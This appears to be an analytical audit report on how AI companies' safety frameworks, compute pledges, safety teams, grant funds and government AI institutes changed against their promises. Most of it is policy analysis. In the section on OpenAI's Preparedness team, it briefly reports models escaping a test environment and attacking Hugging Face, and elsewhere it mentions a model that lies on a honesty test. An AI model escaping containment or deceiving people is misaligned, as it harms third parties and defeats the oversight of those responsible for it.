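| Lapse | 10 February 2025 for the nine that missed the deadline in whole or in part |

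## How company safety frameworks changed after publication

METR's count of twelve published frameworks would have stayed the same even if every company had weakened its framework's requirements, so an auditor also has to check the wording.

### Comparing two versions

An auditor starts by saving every version with the date it took effect. Anthropic lists nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy on its website, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in July 2026. For five of them it posts a redline, a copy that marks every change from the version before. It posts none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the largest rewrites, so an auditor has to compare those with the earlier versions by hand. METR's *Published company policies*, an outside record, also lists all nine versions.

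The auditor then pairs each old clause with its replacement and codes the change:

- weaker, if the company may now do something that the old clause forbade
- stronger, if the new clause forbids something that the old one allowed
- neutral, if the same conduct would satisfy both

Some changes weaken a framework in one respect and strengthen it in another, and the auditor should code those as split. The auditor should also read the full text, because company summaries can leave out deletions. On its web page, Anthropic describes version 2.1 of its policy as "minor updates" and lists only additions and clarifications. The changelog inside the policy also shows that the company had dropped a 2023 promise to define the tests for each new safety level in advance.

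### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the rules for handling dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy themselves. Each level had its own security and deployment measures, and if the models advanced faster than the measures, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

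Anthropic envisaged loosening the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In a footnote, it ruled out using other companies' dangerous language models as an excuse. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on British policy proposals, it called the pause perhaps the most notable part of a policy it was "unilaterally adopting".

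These are the main changes since then:

| Version | Change | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Interval between full tests rises from three months to six | Weaker |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic may lower safeguards if a competitor crosses a threshold without equivalent ones | Weaker |
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Stronger |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Weaker |
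| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral commitment to pause | Weaker |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Security against theft by states becomes a recommendation to the industry | Weaker |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A public Risk Report every three to six months | Stronger |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause | Neutral |
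| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the policy, can request outside reviews | Stronger |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Split |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff | Weaker |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Public Risk Reports must show where Anthropic removed material | Stronger |

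Seven of the 13 changes weakened the frameworks and four strengthened them. Which clauses changed matters more than these totals, because the totals count a change to the number of employees who see a report the same as a change to the promise to pause.

The change in version 3.3 shows why some codes have to be split. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new threshold is stricter because it covers weapons comparable to COVID-19, but looser because the model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A model that greatly helped an expert team without replacing such a specialist could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

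### How the promise to pause disappeared

Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training in two stages. The main text of version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still read "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". But in a footnote, Anthropic wrote that if a competitor crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then also acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, trace this clause to the second version of the policy and say it made every commitment conditional in principle. The clause reversed the 2023 footnote about other companies' models.

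Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations include making strong arguments that a model won't cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It did commit to keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of what it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments".

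Version 3.4, the current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still contains a promise to delay development in two scenarios, both of which involve a "highly capable" model:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk.

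That leaves out the scenario Anthropic fears most, in which several companies have such models and some have poor safeguards. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing.

Much also depends on the definition of "highly capable", which means that a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Version 3.0 set that threshold at compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic clarified in April that this meant overall progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made progress far faster than it would otherwise have been. Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost would also cross it. The same definition determines when Anthropic must submit a heavily redacted Risk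 Report to outside reviewers.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they made a weak case for action by other companies. Governments had moved slowly. And the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for a single company to put in place, since a RAND report had called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Semafor quotes an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

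Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic gave in to this pressure. But a rule that severely penalizes honest test results is a poor rule, and this seems to be the strongest argument for changing it.

The critics' main complaint is about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Karnofsky describes the old pause commitments as "implied". The 2023 text partly supports this, because one passage derives the pause from the promise to follow the safety levels. But in the same document's list of initial commitments, Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause training" before a model outstripped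 its containment measures, so readers had good reason to take the commitment literally.

Williams and Freund say that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding and failed to correct them. They also point out that the public lost a possible warning, because a pause would credibly signal that the danger was serious, and governments might respond. A Risk Report that admitted to high risk while defending a release would have much less effect. They nonetheless came to view the rewrite more favourably, because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the company had not lowered any safeguard already in place. They prefer an openly limited promise to one that the company would break or escape through the footnote.

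That is a fair defence of the company's candour, but it does not affect the code. Anthropic also conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and reckless ones overtake them, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any competitor had forced it to choose.

The date of the lapse is less clear. The first weakening came on 15 October 2024, when version 2.0 took effect, 13 months after publication. An auditor who discounts the footnote, which Anthropic apparently never used, would choose 24 February 2026, 29 months after publication. The earlier date fits the rule that a lapse is the first weakening, but a careful audit would report both dates.

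### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised the revision because it lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Like Anthropic's 2024 footnote, this change weakens the framework because it could permit a release that would have broken the old requirement. OpenAI could now release a model without a given safeguard if a competitor had released a risky model first.

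Google DeepMind strengthened its Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from May 2024, by adding sections on manipulation, on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and on models used inside the company. But the institute's reviewers concluded that the company had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. An auditor would still need to compare the clauses in each version to establish when those commitments lapsed.

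The institute found the same retreat at Meta, so by June 2026 four companies had weakened or voided pledges to pause. However, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. All three set the condition that companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify, and none offered to pause first.

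### Alleged breaches

Rewriting a promise is different from breaking it, so an auditor judges a breach by comparing the text in force on a given day with what the company did that day.

| Company | Promise | What it did | Its answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | To release no model that lies more than half the time on the MASK test | Released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, in August 2025 | The limit did not apply to a coding model | Not delivered |
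| Google | To report publicly on significant new models | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its model card about three weeks later | The first release was experimental | Undetermined |
| Google | To evaluate updates with "meaningful new capabilities" | Released a new Deep Think in February 2026 without publishing new risk evaluations | Earlier evaluations applied, and it had run others | Undetermined |
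| OpenAI | To add safeguards against misalignment to models with high cyber capability | Released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without all of them | The wording was ambiguous | Undetermined |
| Anthropic | To test models every three months | Finished one round in 2024 three days late | It had used the time to improve the tests | Partly delivered |

Gallagher rejects xAI's excuse because a coding model that acts on its own arguably carries a greater risk of loss of control than a chatbot. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, one point under the limit. That score complied with the rule but gives little assurance, because a small change in the testing could have put the model over the limit.

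Google's 2023 White House pledge to report on new models had no deadline, so whether Google kept it for Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on when someone checks. At launch, Google had not published a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. A month later, it had published one. Google could fairly call the release experimental, but the risks to users began when they got access.

Google's own framework specified what would trigger new tests. The updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which looks like a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the old evaluations applied, and then said that Google had done additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which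 led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the newer model. If Google did run the tests, it kept its promise to evaluate, but outsiders cannot check whether it ran them.

OpenAI could not show that GPT-5.3-Codex qualified for the exemption it claimed, because it had no robust way of measuring whether a model can work alone for long periods. OpenAI had also acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. A verdict of "undetermined" may be generous to OpenAI, but it depends on how to read one clause, and no independent party has ruled on that question.

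Anthropic reported its own lapses, which were small. Besides the late tests, it admitted that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to give the safety margin it had promised. It then dropped the fixed margin and doubled the testing interval, explaining that a three-month cycle had led to rushed tests. That explanation is plausible, but the new rules would have allowed the delay that prompted the change.

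### Outside reviewers

One remedy is to have an independent body check whether a company follows its framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how these compliance reviews could work and distinguishes them from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework itself is good enough. Anthropic and G42 had already promised compliance reviews when the paper was written.

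A reviewer could inspect four kinds of evidence: organisation charts and public documents, internal reports, interviews with staff, and the company's models and technical systems. The reviewer could be an accounting firm, a body such as METR that tests models, a law firm, or a combination. Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
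|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | Accounting firm and a model-testing body | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company governs itself | Also internal reports and interviews | Also operations and technical systems |
| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect on releases | None | Delay some until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay some until it complies in key areas |
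| Timing | Occasional | Yearly | Yearly |

The company would pay for the reviewer's fees and its own staff's time, which small developers could be unable to afford. Paying also gives the company some power over its reviewer. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and regulators set the rules in that field. Reviews also create a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a worker at Amazon Web Services who found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. They suggest vetting reviewers and logging every file they open.

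Staff are likely to follow rules more carefully when they expect a review, and outsiders are likely to learn whether the company complied. Reviews could also ease the problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause. Anthropic promises to match competitors only when it has strong evidence that they are safe, and published reviews are one of the few ways it could get that evidence.

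At the minimalist level, though, the public would learn only that someone had carried out a review, which would have settled none of the disputes in the breach table. A reviewer who first turned the framework into a list of specific controls might have spotted OpenAI's disputed clause before the release, when the company could still have clarified it.

A compliance review would not have objected to version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, because a company that rewrites a rule can comply with the new one. Gallagher similarly argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with the thinner framework it wrote for California's law, because that framework is easy to follow. Anthropic still promises a yearly outside review, limited to procedure. It also says it will let outsiders comment publicly on its Risk Reports, but it is required to do so only when a report covers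 highly capable models and omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. In February 2026, Anthropic said its models did not yet trigger this requirement.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is the broadest attempt to compare what companies promise with what they do. Staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. The index covers six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the results across areas.

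On the American grade-point scale, where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 1. The numbers are safer to quote than the letters, since the index gives OpenAI a C in its tables and a C+ in its text.

The institute found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from what the companies did commercially and from their positions on legislation. It therefore calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The institute also reports that Meta scored reasonably on the quality of its whistleblowing policy, but enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models, and all four reversed that position between 2024 and 2026.

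The index is much less useful for tracking change. Anthropic's overall grade was a C+ in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, although in between the company dropped its pause commitment, the largest weakening in the policy's history. One reviewer thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic still had the best framework of the nine, and the grade reflects that.

The institute also acknowledges that it assumes companies' official reports are truthful, often cannot tell a secretive company from a careless one, and cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights. Some indicators measure opinions as much as practice. For example, one records whether a company endorsed the October 2025 call to ban superintelligence, but a company could reject that call and still test its models carefully.

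### Audit entry

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 |
| Promised | To pause if safeguards fall behind | To apply safeguards at set levels of risk | To pause if safeguards fall behind | To release no model that lies more than half the time on MASK |
| Staff | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, which leaders can override | No clear decision-maker | No defined decision-maker |
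| Money | No sum named | No sum named | No sum named | No sum named |
| Outputs | Nine versions, Risk Reports in February and August 2026 | Framework and revision | Framework and revisions | Draft and fuller framework |
| Status | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened, according to the institute's reviewers | Not delivered |
| Lapse | 15 October 2024, or 24 February 2026 if the footnote does not count | April 2025 | By June 2026 | August 2025 |

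## Promised compute and money at OpenAI and the AI Safety Fund

Many of the disputes over safety frameworks were about vague wording. Promises of resources should be easier to audit because they include numbers. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of a stock of compute (computing power) to research on controlling very advanced AI, and a group of companies and donors promised over $10 million to outside safety researchers. Three years later, an auditor can trace most of the money but can't tell how much of the compute OpenAI delivered.

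### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike and Sutskever wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that the company was dedicating to this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

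The words "to date" limit the promise to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Leike and Sutskever gave neither the amount nor a yearly schedule, so OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver. They promised the compute for work on superintelligence alignment, not specifically for the Superalignment team. They called the team their "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute.

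Press reports blurred the wording almost immediately. The South China Morning Post dropped "to date" and described 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include everything the company would buy until 2027. An insider quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

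Suppose, for illustration, that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 million chip-hours a year, and that new purchases raised its yearly supply to 200, 500 and then 1,000 million.

| Reading of the promise (million chip-hours) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, including later purchases | 20 | 40 | 100 | 200 | 360 |
| 20% a year of the July 2023 supply | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
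| 5% a year of the July 2023 supply | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1%, 1%, 2%, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |

The original wording rules out the top row but fits the other three. If OpenAI provided the compute at an even pace within the year, after ten months it would have owed about 17 million chip-hours on the second row, 4 million on the third and less than 1 million on the last. The promise also becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's supply as the company grows. In the fourth year, even the 20 million chip-hours of the second row would be 2% of that supply.

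### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never gave it anything close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's regular compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When its researchers asked for extra chips between budget rounds, executives routinely refused. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

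The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned, Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share of compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

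Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". On 17 May, Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research. The company moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike in a public post and called for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean more testing of current models and less theoretical work on future ones. In the passages Kahn reports, Altman and Brockman did not dispute the shortage or explain what would happen to the 20%.

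In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share of compute at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of OpenAI's total compute at the time, which had probably grown since July 2023, the team's share of the July 2023 total would be somewhat higher.

These accounts are good evidence about the team's ten months. Leike spoke under his own name, and the anonymous sources agreed on the main point, although the two magazines may have interviewed some of the same people. The accounts are weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the promise, because a 1% share in the first year matches the last row of the table and OpenAI could still count other teams' work until July 2027. But it is hard to believe that anyone was following a back-loaded schedule when the people who were supposed to use the compute had never heard of one.

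So the compute promise is "undetermined", while the team has lapsed. "Ended" fits the team better than "absorbed" because, although its staff went to other groups, no successor is known to have taken over its four-year goal.

### OpenAI's later safety teams

Nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) had left by August 2024, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). The company kept forming and reorganising safety teams.

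| Team | Started | What happened | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | Dissolved in May 2024 | Ended |
| Preparedness | 2023 | Work split among other teams by August 2026 | Active or absorbed, disputed |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Disbanded in early 2026 | Ended |
| Safety Systems | By 2024 | Placed under a research executive in July 2026 | Active |

OpenAI's Preparedness team assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophes. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI removed the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024 and that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later stepped down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused ‘Head of Preparedness’* reports that OpenAI was advertising for a new head in December 2025.

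Accounts differ on whether the team still exists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July 2026, weeks after the company's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI spokesperson replied on 18 August that the company had "not disbanded" the team. Both sides agree that senior researchers in separate areas, such as biology and cybersecurity, now lead the work, and OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The dispute hardly matters for the audit, because neither "active" nor "absorbed" is a lapse. It matters more for safety because, as Constantin points out, no single team now has the whole picture.

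Jain's own post came out of another reorganisation. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI told staff in July its safety teams would answer to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Jain took over on an interim basis. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in under two years. The change could bring safety staff closer to the people who build the models, or make it harder for safety staff to object.

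The Mission Alignment team had a different job, promoting OpenAI's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Altman announced Joshua Achiam as its leader on 25 September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist".

Two of these four teams therefore ended within about a year and a half of starting. OpenAI still does safety work, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, covers alignment tests, containment and monitoring of its models. Some of this work could count towards the 2023 promise if OpenAI argued that aligning today's models helps to solve the problem of superintelligence, but nobody outside the company has a rule for deciding whether it counts.

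### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund grew out of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023. The four companies announced the fund that October together with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* puts the initial funding at over $10 million but does not break it down by donor. The companies presented the fund as part of keeping their White House promise to help outsiders find flaws in their models.

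They said that a call for proposals would follow within a few months and grants shortly afterwards. The first grants came in April 2024, without an open call. The Meridian Institute, the nonprofit that ran the fund, invited the researchers, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Open calls followed in late 2024. The fund offered $350,000 to $600,000 for cybersecurity projects lasting up to a year, and hoped to support eight to ten of them.

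In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The Forum made the second round of awards that November, about a year after the calls. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, including Apollo Research, the California Institute of Technology and the University of Toronto. Only three or four of the projects have titles that suggest cybersecurity, so the fund seems to have missed its cybersecurity target.

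| Round | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 12 | $4 million | $333,000 |
| November 2025 | 11 | over $5.2 million | about $473,000 |
| Both | 23 | over $9.2 million | about $400,000 |

These totals come from Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), which describes the fund as a $12 million initiative. If so, the fund had awarded about 77% of its money after two years, leaving at most $2.8 million for running costs and further grants. In a letter in the same report, the executive director writes that "more than $10m" was allocated through the fund. The Forum doesn't explain the difference of about $800,000, which may be direct grants or administration.

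The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes two finished projects from the AI Safety Fund's first round of grants. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote 322 questions that test whether an AI model can help someone solve practical problems in a virology laboratory, and safety teams, regulators and academics can now use them. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons, but the Forum was holding them back until reviewers had checked whether publication would help attackers. That is a good reason for delay, though the Forum promised in 2024 to put research outcomes on the fund's website. An audit of the fund should exclude the large laboratory study described in the same update, because the Forum and another donor, Sentinel Bio, paid for it separately.

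Meridian's closure also weakened the promise that the fund would be independently administered. The Forum, the companies' own industry body, now runs the fund in Meridian's place, and the fund pays people to look for dangers in those companies' models. Nothing suggests that the Forum has steered grants away from awkward subjects, and Apollo's project is about catching AI agents that scheme against their users.

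The fund may also be becoming inactive. As of August 2026, its web page, Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, listed no news after 11 December 2025. If neither the Forum nor the grantees have shown any sign of work since then, the fund will become dormant within weeks under the twelve-month rule. The Forum still plans to spend the remaining money on narrow, urgent projects. Second-round projects could last no more than a year, so their results should be appearing about now.

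The Frontier Model Forum itself is busier. Its *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026. In late 2026 the Forum released a method for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is in cybersecurity, with public comments open until 21 December. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. In 2023 it promised to set up an advisory board with a range of perspectives, but its annual report lists only a board of six executives, one from each member company.

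### What would settle each case

To check whether OpenAI kept its compute promise, an auditor would need three things from the company: the amount of compute it had secured by 5 July 2023, a log of the compute each project used until July 2027, and a rule for which projects count as work on superintelligence. The log should convert chips of different ages into one unit, such as computing operations, because an hour on the oldest hardware does much less computing than an hour on the newest. OpenAI wouldn't have to publish any of this, since the auditor could inspect the records and report only the percentage.

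OpenAI already gives some outside evaluators access. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began evaluating its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring in November 2026. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees and a procedure for disputes. OpenAI could extend these arrangements to its compute records before the July 2027 deadline.

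Auditing the fund requires much less. An auditor can ask the recipients whether the money arrived, and could check the totals against the tax returns that American nonprofits must make public. Those returns might also explain the gap between $9.2 million and "more than $10m". Each donor's payments would be harder to confirm, since the Forum has published only a joint figure.

According to UK AISI, the British AI safety institute, OpenAI has since pledged £5.6 million of the £27 million in the institute's Alignment Project, which has announced 60 grantees. This pledge doesn't replace the compute OpenAI promised in 2023, but the institute and its grantees can confirm whether the money arrived.

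### Audit entry

| | Superalignment | AI Safety Fund | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 July 2023 | 25 October 2023 | 26 July 2023 |
| Promised | 20% of compute secured by then, over four years | Over $10 million for independent safety research | Best practices, research and information sharing |
| Staff | About 25 at the end | Meridian Institute, then the Forum | Executive director, board of six |
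| Money | Compute unknown, reportedly 1–2% | Over $9.2 million awarded of $12 million | Revenue of $2 million, then $3 million |
| Outputs | Research, including the December 2023 experiments | 23 grants, two finished biology benchmarks | 18 briefs, five technical reports, a jailbreak rating method |
| Status | Team: ended. Compute: undetermined | Active. Grants: partly delivered. Independent administration: weakened | Active |
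| Lapse | Team: 17 May 2024. Compute: none before July 2027 | Independent administration: mid-2025 | None |

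## The British and American AI safety institutes

The British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes within days of each other in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Both institutes spend public money, so an auditor can compare the announcements with budget documents, which nobody could do for OpenAI's compute. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

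### Ten million dollars a year

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wrote to Congress with 25 other organisations, notes that this was part of $55 million for NIST's AI work and $1.85 billion for the whole agency.

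The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology upgrades at federal agencies. The loan covers fiscal 2025 and 2026.

| Fiscal year (starts in October) | From Congress | Loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | – | $10 million |
| 2025 | $10 million | about $5 million | about $15 million |
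| 2026 | $10 million | about $5 million | about $15 million |
| 2027, requested | $27 million | – | $27 million |

The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, breaks down the 2027 request into the current $10 million, $0.947 million of adjustments and $16.053 million of new money. The new money would support 34 more staff, with about $11 million going to testing American and foreign systems and $5 million to "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models". The administration sent Congress this request in April 2026, two months before it reportedly told the centre to stop publishing.

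The request has not yet become funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, still puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. The two years covered by the loan ended in September, so the centre may now have a third less to spend than a year ago.

Congress has also considered putting the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved a bill in June to do so, at $20 million a year. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. Accounts differ on why the committee didn't adopt that figure. FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered it as an amendment and withdrew it because nobody yet knew the exact need. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar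 with the talks, who said a House rule capped the bill at $20 million. An auditor should record neither figure as funding, because Congress can authorise a sum and never provide it.

### Where the $84 million estimate comes from

IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. IFP took the tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the Commerce Secretary's announcement of the 2025 renaming. It sorted them into four workstreams and estimated how many people each would need, after talking to members of AI testing organisations and looking at staffing in similar bodies.

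They then priced each post, starting with a salary of $195,200, the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplying by 1.8 for benefits and running costs to get about $350,000. They added one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, and 10% for other overheads. Contracts and grants come to 10% of the resulting total, and computing power to 8%.

Applying these published rates to the four workstreams gives the following, with one support post for every six technical ones:

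| Item | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Support staff | $8.7 million |
| Other overheads | $6.1 million |
| Contracts and grants | $6.7 million |
| Computing power | $5.3 million |
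| Total | about $79 million |

With one support post for every ten, the total drops to about $74 million. The remaining $5 million to $10 million must come from details in IFP's spreadsheet. IFP describes $84 million as both "at least" and "up to" what the centre needs, so it is best read as a round figure for a staff of about 150 specialists plus support.

The weakest part of IFP's $84 million estimate is the number of people. IFP chose that number partly by looking at the British institute, so the estimate's closeness to the British budget does not independently confirm it. IFP also applies one salary to everybody, which it acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. IFP is also campaigning for the money, as a signatory of ARI's letter.

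One of its comparisons looks wrong. IFP writes that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does. That figure would require a federal budget ten times Britain's. Federal spending is about four times as large, so the figure should be nearer $350 million.

IFP also estimated that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million, close to the amount in the 2027 request. That version would run basic tests for weapons and cyber risks and keep a small team for international standards, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or the intelligence agencies.

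### How many people work there

The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* gives the centre's staff as "fewer than 200" and later as 200-odd. Neither figure fits the budget. At IFP's figure for cost per person, 200 people would need $70 million a year, and the $15 million budget would cover about 43, leaving nothing for computing power. Some staff may be on loan from other agencies, but 150 is unlikely. The centre probably has a few dozen people, and if so, the 34 posts in the 2027 request would nearly double its staff.

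### Tests, agreements and guides

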